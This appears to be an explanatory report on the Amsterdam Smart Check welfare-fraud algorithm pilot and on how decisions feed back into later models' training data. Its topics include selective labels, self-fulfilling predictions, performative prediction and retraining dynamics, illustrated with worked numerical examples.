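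The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' initial review so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also had reason to worry about discrimination. In a national scandal over childcare benefits, the government had used an algorithm to profile parents and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children.

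Amsterdam's caseworkers had a different bias. When the city checked their flags, it found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants.

### Old investigations as training data

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that let staff see which features raised a score. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

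The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. The data also covered only people whom staff had already chosen to investigate, so more than half of the cases were labelled worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged 7% of people in ordinary practice.

### The Participation Council's objections

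In autumn 2021, the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the council also objected to using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

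The developers responded by dropping age and using fewer features. This influence was real but narrower than that of Mumford's design groups, which could rethink the work itself. The Participation Council mainly objected to having such a model at all, but the city went ahead. Elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin.

### The city's measure of fairness

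Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. The false positive rate instead divides the number wrongly flagged by the number of people in the group who should not be flagged. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first model show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
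|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |

By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch applicants. By the false positive rate, the gap was about 70%. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The city rejected the share of wrong flags as a measure because it thought this concerned the model's efficiency more than the burden on vulnerable groups.

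The false positive share is practical because an office can calculate it by checking only the flagged files and counting everyone else. But the share can be low in a group with few innocent people even if each of them runs a high risk of being flagged. The table implies that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones did not merit investigation. If the city had brought the false positive share to 10% in both groups, the model would still have flagged 19% of innocent Dutch applicants and 25% of innocent non-Dutch ones. Among ordinary applicants, nearly all of whom are innocent, the false positive share would almost equal the percentage of innocent people flagged.

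The city then ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

So a model trained on the caseworkers' investigations had roughly the opposite bias to the caseworkers. One possible explanation is that caseworkers may have sent Dutch applicants to enforcement on weaker grounds. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, making Dutch applicants look safer in the records than they were. The table shows that a lower share of Dutch applicants merited investigation, which fits this explanation, but nobody has shown that this explanation is correct.

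### Reweighting the training data

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers reweighted the training data so that some old cases counted more than others. They gave more weight to Western nationals who had merited investigation and to non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to the other cases.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula for such weights:

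weight = (share of files from the group × share of files with the label) ÷ share of files with both

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, half Western and half non-Western, 40% of the Western files and 60% of the non-Western files merited investigation.

| Type of file | Files | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, did not | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
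| Non-Western, merited investigation | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, did not | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

For the first row, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 1.25. Weighting doesn't change any labels, but it makes half of each group appear to merit investigation, so the model is less likely to give a higher score to features that are common among non-Western nationals.

In testing, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationals, and the city's results suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Lighthouse Reports also found that the first model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not looked at whether applicants had children.

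Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a similar problem. A model that treats migrants fairly as a group can still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and such biases are hard to detect.

Reweighting can also narrow a gap by making one group worse off. In simulations of medical screening, Ionescu and colleagues found that when a minority group had more true cases, reweighting increased the share of those cases the model missed by 6 percentage points. These extra missed cases accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality, and better detection in the other group accounted for the rest. Overall accuracy hardly changed. In welfare screening, a missed case spares someone an investigation, so the harm falls on the other group, which gets more flags. In Amsterdam, that group would be Western nationals.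 However, the simulations used accurate labels, and the accuracy of Amsterdam's labels was doubtful.

### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the city's research site gives April as the start. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check, an enforcement employee was supposed to check whether a flagged application merited investigation. If it did, a colleague would investigate it, and someone in the income department would make the final decision. Income staff could also send unflagged applications to enforcement. The bias figures concern the model's flags, and each of these steps could have widened or narrowed the gaps before a final decision.

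The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often, while the first model had the opposite bias.

Smart Check also failed to reduce the number of investigations, which was the city's main practical aim. Lighthouse Reports found that the number rose, and that investigators were about as likely to find something wrong as under the old process.

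The threshold probably explains the extra flags. About half of the training cases merited investigation, so a score of 0.56 meant only that a file looked slightly more suspicious than the average investigated case. If 7% of ordinary applications merited investigation and they were otherwise like the training cases, about 9% of files with that score would merit it. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and considers this easy to fix.

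The city's own evaluation, finished at the end of 2023, was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is the better guide to performance because it worked from counts of right and wrong flags and published its data, while the city's page gives only a summary.

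The city's caution about bias seems reasonable. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, the probability would fall to about 4%. The pilot may have been too small to measure the model's bias well, though it was large enough to raise serious doubts about the model.

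Neither evaluation could compare the model with caseworkers screening the same applications. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so any comparison had to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications when the pilot began, but if so, the city did not get a usable comparison from that review.

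### Possible causes of the reversal

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The city never retrained the model on decisions from the pilot, so retraining was not the cause. For the same reason, Smart Check is not an example of a feedback loop, although its training data came from earlier decisions by staff.

Reweighting may have overcorrected, because it pushes scores up for files that resemble those of Western nationals, which could produce more wrong flags among Dutch applicants. But the same reweighted model had appeared to have almost no nationality bias on the 2021–22 applications, so something else must have differed in 2023, even if only by chance. Reweighting by nationality also doesn't explain well the change in how men and women fared, since men were still worse off when the city tested the reweighted model.

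The people applying in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants in ways that affected their scores. The staff who judged the flags may also have changed their standards once a flag could lead to a real investigation. These figures count a flag as wrong if staff considered it wrong, so a change in their judgement could look like a change in the model. To separate these explanations, the city would have needed to have the first model, the reweighted model and the caseworkers screen the same 2023 applications, and have people who did not know the source of each flag judge the results.

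### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown that it needed the project enough to justify that risk. The project manager, Paul de Koning, and others on the team wanted about another year for testing and improvements.

Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

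The old process did not meet the demanding standard of certainty either. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, who by its own analysis were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always thought the existing process was discriminatory, but she and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs and the burden of paperwork instead. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

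The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that it treated groups more equally than staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the City of Amsterdam said its main safeguards against staff bias were a second person who checks every decision on an application and optional training on prejudice. Checking final decisions may do little for people whom a caseworker should not have sent to enforcement. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

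## How decisions become the next model's training data

A retrained model, like Amsterdam's first model, learns from staff decisions, but the old model may have influenced them. To make the new training data, a developer exports closed cases, chooses which to include and picks the database field to use as the label. Nobody has to look at the cases again, so whatever the office failed to find out is also missing from the training data. The label may be missing because nobody saw the outcome, or it may record what the office decided instead of what was true. A successful intervention may have prevented the outcome the model predicted. The model's advice may also have swayed the expert whose answer became the label.

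### Two groups after one round

The earlier example of two groups of 1,000 recipients shows how much depends on the developer's choices. In each group, the model correctly flags 160 of the 200 people who need investigation and wrongly flags 80 others. Reviewers clear half the wrong flags in group A but only a fifth in group B, where wages are harder to verify. The office therefore investigates 200 people in group A and 224 in group B. Suppose every investigation reaches the right conclusion.

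| Training data | Positives in group A | Positives in group B |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, which nobody has | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Everyone, labelled by whether the office investigated | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 224 of 1,000 (22.4%) |
| Everyone, labelled by what investigators found | 160 of 1,000 (16%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |
| Only investigated people, labelled by what investigators found | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 224 (71%) |

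The same year of work can thus make group B look riskier than group A, equally risky, or safer. Group B looks riskier if the developer counts every investigation as a positive, because reviewers cleared fewer wrong flags in that group. It looks safer if the developer keeps only the people who were investigated, as Amsterdam's developer did, because a larger share of the investigations in group B found nothing.

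Labelling everyone by the findings makes the groups look equal, but it counts 40 people in each group who needed investigation as negatives. They are 5.3% of the 760 people in each group whom the model left unflagged. Because the records show that none of the 760 needed investigation, a model retrained on those records will be even less likely to flag similar files.

The same records also distort any test of the old model. Measured against the recorded findings, the model caught all 160 known cases in each group, but it caught only 80% of the people who needed investigation. If every investigated flag counts as correct, 83% of its flags in group A and 93% in group B were right, but the true figure is 67% for both. The model appears more reliable for group B only because reviewers corrected fewer of its mistakes there. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make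 the decisions*, says the core problem new evaluation methods have to address is that the data come from the decision system researchers hope to improve.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail is the standard example of selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant (Lakkaraju et al., 2017, *The Selective Labels Problem*). Likewise, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan.

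Released and jailed defendants with the same records can differ in ways that affect whether they return to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 50 of them come to court with an employer who vouches for them. The judge releases those 50, and 5 fail to return. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 15 would have failed to return. The recorded failure rate is 10%, but it would have been 20% if the judge had released all 100. A model trained on the released defendants would underestimate the risk for the whole group because the database has no field for the employer.

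A developer can try to fill in the missing outcomes by assuming how the jailed defendants would have behaved. The failure rate is 5% if all of them would have returned, 55% if none would have, and 10% if they would have behaved like the released defendants. None of these figures is right, and nothing in the records shows which is closest. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in such labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

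Researchers often assume that cases with the same recorded features are alike whether or not the outcome is known. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives estimates of how fair and accurate an algorithm could be under this assumption, provided that defendants of every recorded type have some chance of release. When the judge has information that the algorithm lacks, the paper's results give only a range. In the bail example, that range would run from 5% to 55%, which is too wide to be very useful.

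Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called *contraction*, which uses differences in judges' leniency to compare a model with judges despite the missing outcomes. Suppose two judges each receive 100 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 with the model's highest risk scores. The remaining 70 were all released, so their outcomes are known. If only 8 of them failed to return, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The method cannot test a policy more lenient than the lenient judge's, because no one knows whether the ten defendants that judge jailed would have returned.

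Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) faced the same gap when they estimated that an algorithm could greatly reduce crime or jailing. Their algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the estimates rest partly on assumptions about what those defendants would have done if released.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that judges decide the amount of bail as well as whether to set it. Two defendants with the same bail may differ only in whether they can pay it, so outcomes may be missing more often for poorer people.

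Hospital records have selective labels when doctors choose whom to test. Developers may then count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, disease in that group will look rarer than it is, much as errors looked rarer in the files that caseworkers only glanced at.

### The decision recorded as the answer

A developer can avoid missing labels by using the decision itself as the label, since every closed case has a decision. The American university whose admissions officers saw two rival scores did this, training its models on past admissions. Such a label is accurate if the model is only meant to predict what officers would decide, but it becomes misleading when someone treats the score as a measure of merit or, in a benefits office, of risk.

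Decision labels do have one advantage, which is that they preserve overrides. When a reviewer clears a wrong flag, the case enters the training data as a negative, and the next model can learn from the correction.

But group A benefits more than group B. In the two-group example, the training data contain 40 corrections for group A and 16 for group B. The data also label as positives 40 people in group A and 64 in group B whom the office investigated for no good reason. Because staff could check wages less easily in group B, the retrained model may predict a higher risk for that group.

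Comparing the new model's outputs with reviewers' decisions can't reveal the problem, because a model that copied every decision, including the mistaken ones, would get a perfect score. Investigators' findings are a better standard, although they cover only the people whom reviewers chose to investigate. If an office stores decisions and findings in separate fields, the developer can at least choose which to use.

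### Treatment that hides the risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Low-risk patients could take antibiotics at home, while high-risk patients needed a hospital bed. In *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) recalls that one program learned patients with asthma were less likely to die.

The pattern in the data was real, because doctors considered pneumonia very dangerous for people with asthma, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. They also tended to seek help sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care but only 5% die with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. The records would make asthma look protective, and a hospital that sent patients with asthma home because of their low risk scores would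 expose them to a risk of death of at least 20%.

The model's prediction is correct as long as doctors keep treating patients as before. It is a mistake to withdraw that treatment because of the prediction, since the treatment made the prediction correct.

Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions in the project, but the researchers chose a simpler statistical method for use with patients. They could read the asthma rule and see that it was dangerous, but they could not see what the neural network had learned. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of another talk by Caruana, shows why this caution was reasonable: years later, a more readable model revealed similar patterns for patients with chest pain and heart disease. The old neural network had probably learned them too, but nobody had noticed because the rule-learning program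 had not produced rules about them.

Doctors had treated the asthma patients without help from a model, but once a model is in use, its warnings can prompt the treatment that hides the risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and in some patients the drop never happens.

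Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 60% risk of low blood pressure, and early treatment prevents half of the 60 expected cases. Only 30 patients develop the condition, so the model appears to have predicted twice the actual risk. If the hospital retrains it on these results without accounting for the treatment, the new version will give similar patients a risk of about 30%. With an alert threshold of 50%, it would no longer warn doctors about these patients, whose risk without treatment is still 60%.

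Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They warn that refitting the model may not be the best response, and recommend modelling the treatment and the outcome together. Balcarcel and colleagues add that hospitals should measure how consistently doctors act on the model's recommendations. If doctors mostly ignored the alerts, early treatment can't explain why so few patients became ill, and the model may be wrong.

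In a benefits office, a caseworker may see a flag on an application, phone the applicant and correct a wrong income figure before the first payment. Because the payment is then correct, a database that records only payment errors will label the application as error-free. The more of these mistakes caseworkers fix in time, the lower the risk the next model will assign to such applications.

### Advice that sways the expert

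Some labels come from an expert's judgement, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan. Developers often treat these labels as the truth, but seeing the model's answer first may influence the radiologist's reading.

Suppose a model reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. A radiologist working alone would have read all 100 correctly but, after seeing the model's answers, accepts 8 of its 20 errors. The radiologist's readings are recorded as the correct answers, and they match the model's on 88 scans, so the model's measured accuracy is 88% even though its true accuracy is still 80%. The next version, trained on these records, will learn the 8 errors as correct answers.

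Errors that radiologists accept from the model do more damage than ordinary carelessness because they are concentrated in the kinds of scan that the model already misreads. A tired radiologist working alone might also misread 8 scans, but those mistakes would be spread over many kinds of scan, and a large dataset would partly dilute them.

The number of errors that enter the data this way depends on how closely people follow the advice, which varied widely between the hiring experiments. Nevada's unemployment appeals tool could be vulnerable to the same problem because state workers judge whether its rulings are correct. A referee who reads a fluent draft first may find it harder to think of a different ruling than one who starts with the evidence.

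A developer who receives only the finished dataset can't tell whether the experts saw the model's answers. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that dataset documentation describe who chose the labels and how they were generated. It should also highlight labels that depended on individual discretion or on a proxy, such as using the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needed. This documentation would let the developer exclude labels that experts assigned after seeing the model's answers, though it would not correct any labels.

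### Five kinds of feedback loop

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops into five kinds according to what the decision changes. They check the classification against 27 papers.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes back | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Too few cases from some groups |
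| Individual | The person | Recommended articles shift a reader's political opinions | Real inequality left by past decisions |
| Feature | The person's recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score | Records that fit some people less well |
| Outcome | The outcome itself | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default | Records that fit some people less well |
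| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Police record crimes only where they patrol | Too few cases from some groups |

The classification puts selective labels in the model loop and treatment that prevents a predicted illness in the outcome loop. It has no obvious place for a decision recorded as the label or for an expert swayed by advice. Its diagram shows the outcome going straight into the dataset, with no person recording it. That simplification fits a lender waiting to see whether a loan is repaid better than a benefits office, where the label may be an official's own decision.

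Some feedback loops have a variant that Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, in which people change their behaviour, not necessarily with malice, to get a better decision. One student who learns the admission criteria might study harder and become better qualified, while another might practise for the entrance test without learning anything else useful. Both students' records improve, so a university that retrains its model on those records may be unable to tell real progress from test practice.

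Feedback loops can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that decides whether to recommend an item to each of 1,000 users from two groups and retrains its model after each round. In their feature loop, the website initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round added accurate information about what users liked, and the bias was gone after 50,000 steps.

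Their other simulations had different results. In the sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left, and one group shrank from 504 people to 89. In the outcome loop, a recommendation made users more likely to click, and a model that was unbiased at first later overestimated one group's interest by about 0.2 and underestimated the other's by the same amount. In the model loop, prediction errors soon disappeared for the group that was more interested in the item but lasted much longer for the other group. The website rarely recommended the item to that second group, so it collected little data that could correct a wrong prediction.

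These results depend on assumptions the researchers chose, so they show what can happen but not how often it does. Still, they suggest when new data will help. The feature loop removed bias because the website received accurate information about both groups. A benefits office that confirms applicants' real incomes might see the same improvement, but one that records "refused, income not verified" would not.

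### Harmful models that look accurate

An agency cannot always detect a harmful model by watching for worsening predictions, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They use a common measure of accuracy, the AUC. For a model that predicts survival, this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

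Their example is a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and then treats only patients with a good predicted chance of surviving that long. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who would benefit most.

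Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. The figures are invented.

| | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| With the model: only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do worse. When treatment is withheld from them, twenty more patients die within six months. This widens the difference in outcomes that the model predicted, so its AUC rises.

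A rising AUC can also be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this depends on whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome and on which patients doctors treated before the model was introduced.

| Who gets treatment under the new policy | Treatment before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high chance of a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
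| Patients with a high chance of a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |

This happens because only one group's treatment changes in each case. If the AUC rises, the gap between the groups has widened, so either the patients with better prospects are doing better or those with worse prospects are doing worse. The last row is like the sepsis example, where treating high-risk patients brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's. The AUC falls because the treatment works, and a hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would make patients worse off.

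Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that some disappointing evaluations of models already in use may need a second look, citing a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues of a widely used sepsis model. A model may score poorly because it transfers badly to new hospitals or because doctors have acted successfully on its warnings, and accuracy figures alone don't show which.

The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced and then followed it exactly. The simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, even without unusually strong treatment effects, but the study used no patient data. Real doctors also override models. If they still gave radiotherapy to some patients with fast-growing tumours, the records would contain some evidence that it helped, although doctors might have chosen the fittest patients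 for it.

Checking the model's calibration would reveal the change in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. After the new policy begins, only 20% of the patients with that score survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed outcomes, either because nobody's treatment changed or because the change had no effect. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, so a hospital would be wrong to treat every such loss as a fault. The direction of the error can suggest whether the model helped or harmed patients, provided that nothing else has changed. A more reliable test is a trial that randomly assigns some doctors to use the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

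A retrained model can learn from deaths that the earlier model's predictions helped cause. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model used to decide who may receive ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Trained on data from 2015 to 2020, the model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a chance of at least 10%, so it excludes these patients and they die. A version retrained on data from 2020 to 2025 then predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved enough in those years to save some of them, but the hospital's records can't show this because none of them received it.

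A prediction can be self-fulfilling even without software. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support for that reason. The patient then dies as predicted, whether or not they could have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when a patient would have died anyway. Although the two are very different for the patient, they leave the same entry in the records, and a model trained on those entries would count both as correct predictions of death.

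### How often hospitals update their models

Many clinical models have not been retrained. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 articles, published from 2010 to the start of 2024, that described 56 models in clinical use. Only seven of the models (13%) had been updated after their introduction, although hospitals may have made later changes that the articles do not cover.

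Four of those seven updates were recalibrations, which adjust a model's scores to match the outcomes a hospital observes. Recalibration alone can hide harm, though it sounds safer than full retraining. In the radiotherapy example, a recalibrated model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival instead of 40%. Its predictions would match the new death rate, so the hospital could not tell from the model's accuracy figures that it should start treating those patients again.

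Saelmans and colleagues recommend updating models partly because it could help identify and reduce bias. Updating is reasonable when a hospital's patients or equipment have changed since the model was built, but much riskier when outcomes have changed because doctors acted on the model. A hospital that does not record who received which treatment will have difficulty telling these causes apart.

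## What repeated retraining leads to

An office that retrains its model every year trains each version partly on data that the previous version influenced. Over several rounds, the effects can fade, keep growing or swing back and forth. Most of the best-known results come from theorems or simulations, so they depend on the assumptions made. Field observations are harder to obtain because one workplace can take years to go through several versions of a model.

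### Predictions that move their own target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose 10 of every 100 borrowers would default if the bank made no predictions, and predicting *x* defaults per 100 changes the true number to 10 + *bx*. The bank trains its first model on old records, so the model predicts 10. If *b* is 0.5, using this model raises defaults to 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. The bank then retrains the model to predict 15, which raises defaults to 17.5, and so on.

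| Prediction | *b* = 0.5 | *b* = −0.5 | *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second model | 15 | 5 | 22 |
| Third model | 17.5 | 7.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth model | 18.8 | 6.3 | 53.7 |
| Fifth model | 19.4 | 6.9 | 74.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | 6.67 | no limit |

Retraining stops changing the prediction when *x* = 10 + *bx*, which means *x* = 10 ÷ (1 − *b*). This gives 20 for *b* = 0.5 and 6.67 for *b* = −0.5. Each round multiplies the gap between the prediction and this value by *b*. When *b* is −0.5, the gap halves and changes sign each round, so the predictions alternate above and below 6.67. When *b* is 1.2, the formula gives −50, which is not a possible number of defaults, and each round moves the prediction further from it. The seventh model would predict 129 defaults per 100 borrowers, so something outside the formula would have to stop the growth before then.

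A positive *b* makes a prediction self-fulfilling, because the outcome moves towards it. A negative *b* makes it self-defeating, for example when a hospital predicts 10 falls per 100 patients and nurses take precautions that prevent some of them.

The final predictions are accurate in both cases but can easily mislead. When the bank's model settles at 20, half of the defaults happen only because of its predictions. The hospital's figure of 6.67 does not include the falls that nurses prevented.

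### When retraining converges

A real model has many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which Perdomo and colleagues write together as θ. They write *D*(θ) for the data that result from using the model. Its *performative risk* is its average loss, or prediction error, on those data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over cases *Z* from *D*(θ)

Here θ affects both the predictions and the cases. Retraining ignores the effect on the cases. It takes the data produced under the current model as given and finds the best model for them:

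θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over cases *Z* from *D*(θ(current))

A model is stable if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × β ÷ γ < 1

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's smallest upward curvature around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the bank example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of *b*, so the condition εβ/γ < 1 means that *b* lies between −1 and 1.

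Perdomo and colleagues also constructed examples in which retraining never settles because one of these conditions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that even when all the conditions hold, retraining would need infinitely many rounds to reach the stable point exactly, so in practice developers stop once the updates are small enough.

A decision threshold can prevent convergence. In the earlier sepsis example, early treatment led the retrained model to lower patients' estimated risk of low blood pressure from 60% to 30%, below the alert threshold of 50%. Doctors therefore don't treat the next 100 patients early, 60 of them develop the condition, and the third model predicts 60% again. With further retraining, the predictions will alternate between 30% and 60% forever. No stable point exists, because moving the score from 49% to 51% changes every patient's treatment.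 In a real hospital, patients' scores would cross the threshold at different times, so the swings might partly average out.

An agency can rarely check the convergence condition in advance, because it does not know how a model it has not yet used would change the data.

### Why the most accurate model may not be stable

Perdomo and colleagues call a model *optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. They show that an optimal model can differ from a stable one, using an example about biased coins that also applies to borrowers.

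Suppose a bank has equal numbers of riskier and safer borrowers. If it predicted a 50% chance of default for everyone, 70% of the riskier borrowers and 30% of the safer ones would default. Raising or lowering the prediction for either group by one percentage point moves that group's true default rate 0.2 points in the same direction.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for riskier borrowers | 75% | 83% |
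| Riskier borrowers who default | 75% | 77% |
| Prediction for safer borrowers | 25% | 17% |
| Safer borrowers who default | 25% | 23% |
| Average squared error | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The optimal model overstates the default risk of the riskier borrowers. This causes more of them to default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict, and that gain outweighs the error in the predicted rate. Retraining would replace this model, because fewer of these borrowers would default than the 83% it predicts.

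"Optimal" therefore refers only to prediction error, and a bank that minimized that error would push more of its riskier customers into default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a related concept, *performative power*, which is a firm's ability to steer people through its predictions, possibly towards outcomes more profitable for the firm.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the model has little influence on the data and the loss meets certain conditions. Retraining then finds a model that is nearly as accurate as possible, though that model may still be harmful.

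### Models trained on their users' decisions

A model in a benefits office can change a caseworker's decision, though not whether the application contains an error, and that decision may become the next model's label. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses this situation using a hypothetical company that cannot afford to find out the correct answers, so it trains each version of its model on decisions people made with the help of the previous version.

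Their analysis uses a curve on a graph. The horizontal axis shows how well the model performs alone, and the vertical axis shows how well people perform with it. Both are measured against the truth, which the company cannot see. On the diagonal, people using the model perform as well as the model alone.

Where the curve is above the diagonal, people using the model perform better than the model does alone. The next version learns from their decisions, so it performs as well alone as people did with the old version. Performance falls where the curve is below the diagonal, because people make the results worse and the next version learns from those decisions. Each point where the curve crosses the diagonal is a stable point, because people do exactly as well as the model there and retraining doesn't change its performance.

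A curve can cross the diagonal several times. Suppose two offices have equally skilled caseworkers, and their curve crosses the diagonal at 50, 70 and 90 correct decisions out of 100. One office buys a model that gets 72 decisions right and the other buys one that gets 68 right. These invented figures show how well each version might perform:

| | First model | Second | Third | Fourth | Eventually |
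|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 72 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
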